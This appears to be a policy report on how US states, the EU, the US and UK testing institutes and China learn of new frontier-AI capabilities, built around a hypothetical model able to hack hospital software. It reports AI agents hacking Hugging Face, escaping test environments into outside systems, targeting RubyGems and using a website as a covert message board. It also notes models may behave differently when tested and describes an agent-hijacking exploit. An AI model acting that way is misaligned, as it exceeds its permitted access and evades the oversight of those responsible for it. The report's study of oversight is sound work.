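No state would be entitled to an incident report, because nobody stole the weights, suffered an injury or lost control of the model, and the model did not deceive anyone. The 24-hour rule applies only when a critical safety incident has created the danger, so it would not apply here, however alarmed the engineer may be. The longer deadlines, three days in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California, would not apply either, because there is no incident to report.

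The company might have to send the states an internal-use summary, but it would first have to assess whether its own use of the model posed a catastrophic risk. If it had sent its last summaries on 31 January and kept to a three-month schedule, the next would reach the states on 30 April, 88 days after the discovery. If it had chosen a six-month schedule in California, the Office of Emergency Services would not receive the next summary until 31 July, 180 days after the discovery. New York could refuse such a schedule, and Illinois probably could too. If the company concluded that people supervised the model closely enough to prevent an attack, the summary might not mention hospitals.

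New York might not receive even that, because the RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. A company that built the model in California and let only its Californian staff use it could argue that the act did not yet apply.

A transparency report would be due when the company released the model. If it did so on 1 June, the public and all three states could read about the model's risks 120 days after the discovery. The report would be due earlier if the company gave selected partners the model for ordinary use, but not if it shared the model mainly for evaluation. The company could remove details from the report to protect cyber security or public safety, and it would have good reason to do so before the software's maker had fixed the flaw.

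A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue would not have to submit an internal-use summary or discuss risk in its transparency report. It could therefore comply with all three laws without ever telling a government about the ability. Any of these companies could call the authorities on 1 February, but none of the laws would require it to.

### From the states to Washington

If the 30 April summary describes the ability, state offices will learn of it, but much of the capacity to test the model and warn software makers nationwide belongs to federal agencies such as CAISI and the NSA. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General send critical safety incident reports to the federal government. Its list of what they may send omits internal-use summaries, and only staff with "a specific need to know" may read those summaries. A lawyer might argue that a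 federal cyber analyst qualifies, but a cautious office could decide otherwise. Illinois's list also omits the summaries.

New York's act expressly allows DIGIT to pass incident reports and summaries to other government bodies. This makes New York the most useful of the three states to the federal government, though a model used only in California may fall outside New York's law. The surest solution is for the developer to send the same summary directly to CAISI, which takes almost no extra work but is voluntary.

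None of the three laws requires the state to forward reports to the federal government, sets a deadline for doing so or names the agency that should receive them. Before sharing a report, California and Illinois must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cyber security and national security. This requirement makes companies more willing to be candid, but it also delays the warning. State officials have to understand the report, decide whether to share it and find the right recipient before federal officials can begin to understand it.

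How long this takes depends partly on the states' technical staff. California's cyber security centre already helps public bodies defend their networks, so it is a sensible place to report the hospital case, but a less obvious one to report a model that can design pathogens. The job moves of people who worked on Ziosi and colleagues' report are a small sign of how widely such expertise is in demand. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

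New York is also building its own testing capacity. The Paypers reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, more than five times what CAISI receives in a year. But the RAISE Act does not require developers to give it models before release, so it may have to start with models that the public can already use. New York and Illinois will charge large developers to cover the cost of running their laws, which should make the offices' funding less dependent on yearly budget decisions.

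State reporting laws largely do not cover classified work. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and all three laws exclude the federal government's lawful activities from what counts as catastrophic risk. If a company developed the hospital ability under a secret contract with a defence agency, that agency would know about it, but California might never learn of it. The states would also struggle to judge how urgent a report was if the relevant intelligence was classified, since their staff would need federal clearances to see it.

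The state laws replace only part of the reporting that the federal government lost in January 2025. Companies' frameworks describe how they protect their model weights, and their transparency reports give some safety test results. But the states don't receive plans for training runs or the location and size of computing clusters, both of which the federal order covered. The state laws also have no lower threshold for biological models, so the developer of a protein-design model like ESM3 would fall outside them.

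### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried to restrict state AI laws while requiring little itself. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes Executive Order 14365, which President Trump issued on 11 December 2025, as threatening states with the loss of federal funding if their AI laws conflict with national policy. Colorado, Utah and Texas were among the states that abandoned or narrowed AI legislation. New York still amended the RAISE Act after the order, and Illinois still passed SB 315.

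Congress could do more than the president to override the states, because a federal statute can pre-empt, or take precedence over, state law. A discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026 would have made the three states' common approach national and pre-empted other state law, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Trahan's November version of the FRONTIER Act would keep more protective state laws in force. Until Congress decides, large developers have reason to follow the strictest state rules everywhere, much as many companies adopted European privacy rules worldwide. If they did, California would in practice receive reports within New York's 72-hour deadline, though its own law would still allow companies the full 15 days.

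The states have also prepared for a federal reporting system. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are equivalent to or stricter than the state's, and developers can then choose to follow the federal rules instead. A developer that chooses the federal rules and fails to follow them violates state law, even if they were only guidance. The consultancy KPMG considers it unclear whether such provisions would protect the state laws from a federal challenge.

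If federal incident reporting rules took the place of its own, California would still require internal-use summaries, but a developer could report incidents to the federal government without sending the state a copy. New York would require the developer to send it a copy at the same time. In Illinois, a designated federal document could replace the whole act, including the summaries, but only if the document required equivalent independent audits.

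## Notification and incident duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers to give notice of a very large model before they finish training it, which California, New York and Illinois do not. Developers must also report serious incidents. Both the notices and the reports go to the AI Office in the European Commission. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had rules in July 2025 requiring developers to report incidents involving general-purpose models. The European duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

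### Notice of a systemic-risk model

Article 51 of the Act applies the strictest duties to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider (the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. The reason, according to an explanatory passage in the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, is that training takes a lot of planning and companies set aside the compute in advance.

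The notice has to include enough information to show that the model meets the condition. For a model above the compute threshold, an estimate of its training compute may be enough. Article 52 does not require the further details that Belfield proposes, such as a forecast of the model's capability.

A provider can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It announced the appointment of the panel's 60 independent experts in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The criteria the Commission lists for designation include test results, the number of users and access to tools, so they could cover a capable model below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3. But someone has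 to notice such a model first, so designation is of little use as an early warning.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Only the Code's safety and security chapter deals with dangerous capabilities. The other chapters cover transparency and copyright.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the Code's signatories, and *The EU Code of Practice* adds Amazon and xAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, while the others signed all three. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. It must still comply with the Act, but it can show compliance another way, and the Code's deadlines do not apply to it.

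The chapter first requires a framework describing how the company assesses and reduces risk. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the company must confirm this framework no later than four weeks after it notifies the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework.

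The company must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. This gives officials a written forecast to compare with what happens. If a company expected to reach its next cyber tier in 2028 and got there in February 2027, officials would have good evidence of a capability jump. However, the estimate can be a wide range of dates, and one tier may cover a great deal of progress.

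The company must also submit a Model Report before placing a model on the market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the report describes the model and how the company assessed and reduced its risks. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version at once.

The Code also covers existing models that improve. A company must update its Model Report if something materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use, so a better harness could trigger a report without a new training run. The company must also generally send an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

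The deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm:

| Harm involving the model | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Within 5 days |
| Death of a person | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Within 15 days |

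The time limit starts when the company learns that its model was involved. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause.

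### One model from plan to release

Suppose the company in the hospital example has signed the safety and security chapter. It trains its model on 100,000 H100s, which take 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and plans to sell the model in Europe.

| Date | What happens | What the AI Office hears |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2026 | Managers approve the run | Nothing yet |
| 16 November | Two weeks have passed | Notice that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP |
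| 2 December | Training starts | Nothing |
| 4 December | The run passes 10^25 FLOP | Nothing new |
| 14 December | Last day to confirm the framework | A copy by 21 December, if it is new or has changed |
| 31 December | The run ends and post-training begins | Nothing |
| 1 February 2027 | An engineer finds that the model can break into hospital software | Nothing |
| 1 June | The model goes on sale in Europe | The Model Report, or an interim version |
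| 22 June | Last day for a late report | The full Model Report |

The AI Office would learn of the model 77 days before the engineer's discovery and of the ability 120 days after it. If the company claimed that it did not know the run would pass the threshold until the run passed it, it could send the notice as late as 18 December, which would still be before the end of training.

A few provisions could shorten the gap in reporting between December and June. A company must reassess its framework if a model's capabilities change materially in a way that undermines the framework, and the AI Office receives any resulting update. But if the framework already has a tier for models that can break into important systems, discovering that a model has this ability may not require an update. The Code also requires quick tests at set points during development, but the company need not send the results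 to the AI Office before the Model Report.

Officials could also use the November notice as a reason to ask questions. They would know which company to contact and roughly when its model would be ready. It is less clear whether the company would have to answer before release.

### Models outside the European market

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer could argue that it therefore has nothing to notify until release. Recital 112 is strong evidence against that reading because it explains why a provider can give notice while it is still planning, so a company that intends to sell its model in Europe would be unwise to wait until release to notify.

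A company that does not intend to place a model on the EU market probably has no duties to the AI Office. A recital in the EU AI Act treats a model as placed on the market if the company builds it into a product sold in the EU. But it exempts purely internal use that is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that only helps its developer's researchers write code would probably be exempt.

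An alarming discovery can widen the gap, because it gives the company a reason to keep the model off the market. If the engineer's finding led the company to cancel its European launch, the Model Report would never be due. If the company started selling the model in the United States in June but waited until 1 September to offer it in Europe, the report could arrive 212 days after the discovery. By then, officials in Brussels might have read about the ability in the American press.

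This gap has become the subject of a legal dispute since the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and Anthropic's later disclosure that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers quoted in the press say the exclusion puts such tests beyond the Act's reach. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that a Commission official disagreed, saying the Act may apply if a model escapes from its test environment and this affects the EU market.

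Both readings have some support in the text. The companies meant to run closed tests, which supports the lawyers' reading, but an agent that gets into another company's production systems is operating in real-world conditions, whatever its developer intended. The exclusion also does not obviously protect a company testing a model it already sells. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has no legal right to reports from the period before release, when the first signs of a new ability usually appear.

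### When an incident is serious

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Under the Act, an event is a serious incident only if it causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law on fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, and the engineer's discovery caused none of these.

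The Code goes a little further because it counts a serious security breach as an incident. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives stolen model weights and cyberattacks as examples. Unlike in California, a signatory would have to report stolen weights even if nobody had been hurt. Companies must consider near misses when they reassess their frameworks but need not file an incident report for each one.

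Nobody has explained exactly how serious an incident must be to require a report. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code does not settle the reporting criteria. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents, but it covers only high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act, and expressly excludes reports under Article 55.

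OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows how much the EU's reporting rules leave to the company. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* that the company filed no report about RubyGems, a public registry of software packages that its agents had targeted in May. Independent researchers revealed the episode in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a newly found flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. It also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

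Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious" narrowly. That reading could be correct if the definition is based on harm. The agents' behaviour would still have interested officials trying to judge what the newest models could do, and people outside the company, rather than OpenAI, made it public.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A company may also be slow to notice a reportable incident. Anthropic found its three cases only when it reviewed more than 140,000 test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and the Code's deadlines do not count the time before such a search.

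Informal contact worked fairly well that summer. On 31 July, two days before the Commission gained the power to compel answers, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

### Who checks the figures

Providers estimate their own training compute, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept estimates accurate to within 30%. A company that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP could in good faith send no notice, even if the true figure were 1.17 × 10^25. This margin of error matters more for a smaller company whose model is unusually capable for its compute than for the largest developers, for whom it hardly matters because their runs pass the threshold many times over.

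A company that trains a model with less compute than the threshold might still have to give notice, because the legal condition is high-impact capability, and exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has it. But the company would have to judge that its model matched the best in the world, and doing so would subject it to heavier duties, which gives it a reason not to. The Code also allows small and medium-sized companies to be exempted from some of its reporting commitments.

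The AI Office has few people to look for undeclared models. In June 2026 it had more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security. They are well placed to understand the hospital case, but they might need outside help with a report on a model that can design pathogens. The Scientific Panel can provide some of that help, although most of its members have university jobs.

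*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes growing doubt about whether European regulators have the resources to enforce the Act. The AI Office also handles copyright, so the safety unit is unlikely to grow as fast as the number of reports.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far above the maximum penalties in the state laws. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

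The AI Office used its new powers within the month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and how they monitor use after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests, which means the EU has a legal channel to developers that the US government mostly monitors from a distance.

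The Commission turned to the summer's incidents on 9 October, when it called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel. According to the Commission, the experts discussed loss of control, ways to monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the panel that the requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

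Five days later Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the hacks because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin adds that TNW had not verified the report. As of mid-October the Commission had not announced a breach of the Act or a penalty.

The topics that the Commission has made public do not include what a company's newest model can do that its last one could not, which matters most for early warning. The law would probably allow the Commission to ask about this. Mondaq explains that the Commission can request whatever it needs to check compliance with Article 55, which requires providers to evaluate their models. If the answers fall short, the AI Office can run its own evaluation, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for this. The Commission has also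 opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and companies that build products on others' models.

### How Europe heard of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, before any of these powers took effect. If the company intended to place the model on the EU market, Article 52 already required it to notify the Commission, but the Commission could not yet punish a failure to do so. Whether the Commission received a notice is not public.

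CERT-EU, the service that defends the EU institutions' networks, published a note that April urging defenders to adapt because AI was changing the economics of finding vulnerabilities. In the European Parliament, the Polish member Piotr Müller asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. By the time Virkkunen's answer appeared in June, Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, access to Mythos. The access could help ENISA find and repair weaknesses, but it came about two months after the public announcement and so gave no advance warning.

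Virkkunen noted in the answer that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August. In July the EU adopted a broader response, the Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI. The version published by the Council of the European Union acknowledges that companies develop frontier capabilities mainly outside the EU. It relies on tests by UK AISI, part of the government of a former member state, as evidence of how fast those capabilities are growing.

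The plan provides for guidance to help European organisations gain access to advanced models, and the European Commission says that ENISA and the Commission's research centre will build a secure platform for testing AI in cyber security. The guidance will help a hospital or power company work out whom to ask for access and how, but the developer still decides whether to grant it unless the AI Office can use the Act to demand access.

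## Government testing before release

A government with access to a model can look for new abilities without waiting for the developer to find and decide to report them. In the hospital example, a tester who asked the model to check the same network software might have found the way in before the engineer did. The United Kingdom and the United States both test frontier models before release, but only if the developer agrees.

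### From agreement to report

Testing normally begins with a standing agreement that covers confidentiality and what each side may do with the results. For each new model, the developer and the testers must agree on which version to test, what access the testers will have, and for how long.

The choice of version matters because developers may keep training a model until shortly before its release. If testers receive a copy on 1 April and the model goes on sale on 1 June, their tests will not cover two months of post-training. The developer could leave the model unchanged once testing starts, but it would give up two months of improvements. A less demanding compromise is to repeat a few of the tests on the final version.

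The kind of access testers get also matters, because the version customers use may refuse to attack hospital software, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done it. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers also need a harness that brings out the model's full ability, and the developer usually knows best which harness does that.

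The time testers need depends on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on UK AISI's Zero Energy network took 15.4 hours, so ten such runs would take more than six days one after another, or less than a day if run at the same time. A study of whether a model helps amateurs in a laboratory can take far longer because it needs volunteers, and more computing power doesn't make them work faster.

Testers can run many automated tasks quickly, but some findings require patient manual work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked it after release. Its experts found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought the product's other defences made them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking,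 a technique for taking control of an AI agent's actions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

CAISI was testing a product's security, not looking for a new ability in a model, but the case shows how easily a test can end too early. If the team had stopped at its first conclusion, its report would have been falsely reassuring.

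After the tests, the developer usually receives the findings so that it can fix what it can. NIST says evaluators from other US agencies may take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts. A cyber specialist at another agency could therefore learn of the hospital ability during testing. Someone would still have to tell an official who could order a response.

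### The two institutes

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not a regulator. It can't demand access to a model or delay a release if the results are alarming. Its advantages are its funding, its technical staff and its habit of publishing, which lets governments without their own testers learn from its work. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both UK AISI and CAISI.

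CAISI's agreements cover more of the American industry. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for tests before and after release and allow testing in classified environments, where staff can use secret intelligence about real targets or attackers.

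By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of advanced models that had not yet been released, so companies do share models early, but the total doesn't indicate how early or whether any of the tests surprised officials.

CAISI has been renamed CAISSI, though the older name remains in common use. The change probably follows from Trump's order of 29 September 2026, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

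The changes to the centre's management are more important. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also serves as acting director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing a report in The Information, says the administration planned in October to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

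Moving the officials could speed up warnings, because people who understand the tests would work beside people who can act on them. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that the White House might alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, since the centre has stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress began asking why the centre's reports on particular AI systems had stopped.

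### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The clearest published example of a government test revealing a jump is UK AISI's April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from the first foothold to full control. It completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had averaged 16 steps.

Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can carry out the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate how often it would succeed. If each attempt had the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 65%. An official could tell a minister that the attack was now possible from start to finish, but not whether an attacker should expect to need two attempts or fifteen.

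The two models' results also use different measures. "Three in ten" counts only finished attacks, while "16 steps" includes progress in unfinished ones. Reporting only finished attacks would have hidden how far Opus 4.6 usually got. The step count gave officials some notice that the older model was already about halfway, although they could not assume that the second half would be as easy as the first.

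This network, unlike the later Zero Energy network, had planted paths for the attacker to find, so success on it did not show that Mythos Preview could break into a network without planted paths.

The April result was useful because it showed whether the model could complete an attack by itself, which is one of the things the official in the hospital example would ask. The result came in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the public learned of it after the company had been using the model internally for weeks.

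### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed his order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* says the order clearly came in response to Mythos and other increasingly powerful models. The same day, Anthropic announced that it was expanding access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

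*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gives agencies 60 days to set up two things, one of which is a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at hacking and defence. The process must include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others.

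The other is a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners

Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for companies to train models to pass it, and lets officials include techniques they would not want to publish. But a developer can't check for itself whether its model exceeds a secret threshold, so it has to ask officials or wait for them to ask first. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so agencies can keep the threshold secret.

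Suppose the company in the hospital example plans to give partners its model on 1 May 2027 and offers officials the full 30 days of access beforehand. Officials get access on 1 April, 59 days after the engineer's discovery. If they need two weeks to find the ability, they learn of it about two weeks before the states might read about it in a quarterly summary. Officials could learn of the ability much sooner if the company asked in January whether the unfinished model qualifies, because the NSA's tests might then reveal it before the engineer does.

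Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how much the order would have helped had it been in force earlier. Internal use of the model began at least six weeks before the April announcement. If the first partners received it on the day of the announcement, a full 30-day window would have opened at least 12 days after internal use began. Officials would have had the model for up to a month before any outside organisation did, at a time when the most important question was how quickly to repair old software.

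The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to check software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Testers who found a flaw in hospital software could report it there. The order directs CISA to help infrastructure operators, including rural hospitals, gain access to cyber security tools and, where appropriate, to covered models. But a new ability to design pathogens would not qualify a model for the 30 days, because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities. Officials would have to learn of it through CAISI's ordinary agreements.

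Much else depends on the framework, which was due on 1 August. A White House official confirmed in August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There are good reasons to hide a benchmark, but they apply much less to the rules on how a company asks for a test and which office must receive the results. A small developer that has never dealt with the NSA may need those rules most.

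### How voluntary the access is

An early, unsigned draft would have made testing before release mandatory, and a later draft set the period of access at 90 days. The final text bars reading its section on frontier models as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That wording limits what officials can do under the section but does not reduce their powers under other laws.

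The administration used other means within the month. In June it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, including Fable 5, and the company had to disable them for every customer. The order shows that a developer could be free to refuse a test and still lose the ability to sell its model. However, the framework did not exist yet, so the case is not evidence of how officials treat a company that follows it.

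OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 Sol that summer. The order could not have compelled this, but a developer that knows what happened to Fable 5 has a strong commercial reason to let officials see a model before release and to accept a slower launch if they suggest one.

Anthropic had another reason to treat requests from Washington as more than voluntary. Shortly before Mythos Preview came out, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label, and the case was unresolved when Trump signed the order. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that giving officials a say in who receives a model early could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The order provides no criteria for choosing the trusted partners,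 according to Mondaq.

This kind of pressure probably gets officials access to more models than a purely voluntary scheme would, but it may also make companies more guarded about what they volunteer. A developer that expects an alarming test result to shut it out of the market has a reason to hand the model over late, with as little testing time and as weak a harness as it can justify. Companies would have less to fear from an honest test if the law required testing and set published limits on what officials may do with the results.

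### China's filing before public release

Chinese law requires companies to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots. The requirement is part of the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, oversees the process.

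The assessment mainly examines what a model says. A technical standard of February 2024 listed 31 risks, including content that threatens state power or national unity, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or commercial rights. It required companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and the model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled. Companies also had to prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it had to refuse at least 95% of those tested. A company could do the assessment itself or hire someone else.

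A Chinese official who read such a file would learn a lot about what the model refuses to discuss, but probably little about whether it could hack into a hospital's computers. A more capable model might even produce a file with less of note in it, because it follows the refusal rules more reliably. The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so the filing misses internal deployment, as testing before release does in the West.

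China's system is better at ensuring that the government has a file on each public chatbot, because companies can't legally launch one without filing. American developers don't have to contact CAISI before a launch. If China added demanding tests of cyber and biological abilities to the filing, companies would have to let officials check those abilities in every public model before launch.

| Arrangement | Can the government insist? | When officials see the model | What they mainly examine |
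|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI agreements | No | When the developer agrees, often before release | Cyber abilities and other security risks |
| CAISI agreements | No | Before or after release | Cyber, chemical, biological and other national security risks |
| Executive Order 14409 | Not under the order | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Cyber abilities |
| China's filing | Yes | Before a public service opens | Forbidden or harmful content |

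### What a test before release can miss

The usual objection to testing a finished model is that by then the company has already been using it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, gives three reasons such tests fall short. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, may do its worst damage inside the company. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester who receives only the model can't see. And the model may recognise the test and behave differently.

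Apollo has an interest in the conclusion, since it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, someone who works inside a company and follows a model as it develops. Its argument is also mainly about misbehaviour. A final test can still reveal an ability like the one in the hospital example if the testers ask the right question and the model performs as well as it can. The main drawback of relying on a final test to find such an ability is the delay. In the example, officials get access only after 59 days, and the engineer's colleagues can use the model throughout that time.

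Testers also choose in advance what to test for. A government that builds its tests around hacking, pathogens and chemical weapons will learn more about those than about fraud, persuasion or research into AI itself. This is partly unavoidable, because nobody can test for everything in 30 days. Officials could reduce the risk of missing a jump in an untested area by reserving a few days for open exploration, in which experts use the model on their own problems and note whatever surprises them. The engineer found the hospital flaw in much the same way.

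Agents make testing harder. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the result, such as whether an agent booked the correct flight, so they can miss a serious mistake along the way. They could also miss a new ability. For example, a model might break a security product that no model had broken before but still fail to reach the final target in a simulated network. Somebody would have to read the record of the attempt to notice, and that record can be long.

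Testing models before release takes staff, and CAISI has few for the five large developers with which it has announced agreements. Other AI systems can help read the test records, but a government that relies on them needs a way to know what they miss. If two companies launched models in the same month, CAISI might have to shorten each test, borrow people from other agencies or barely test one of the models. UK AISI's larger budget makes this problem smaller for Britain, but the institute can share with American officials only what its agreements with developers allow.

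### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies with access comparable to an employee's. These evaluators could see a model's abilities rise during training, months before CAISI might receive a copy.

The companies would choose the evaluators, who would work for private organisations. Anthropic named Accenture first, with its AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they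 assess. Accenture would be a poor choice by that standard.

METR, a non-profit that had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, fits it better. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, which would give officials somebody outside the company to ask.

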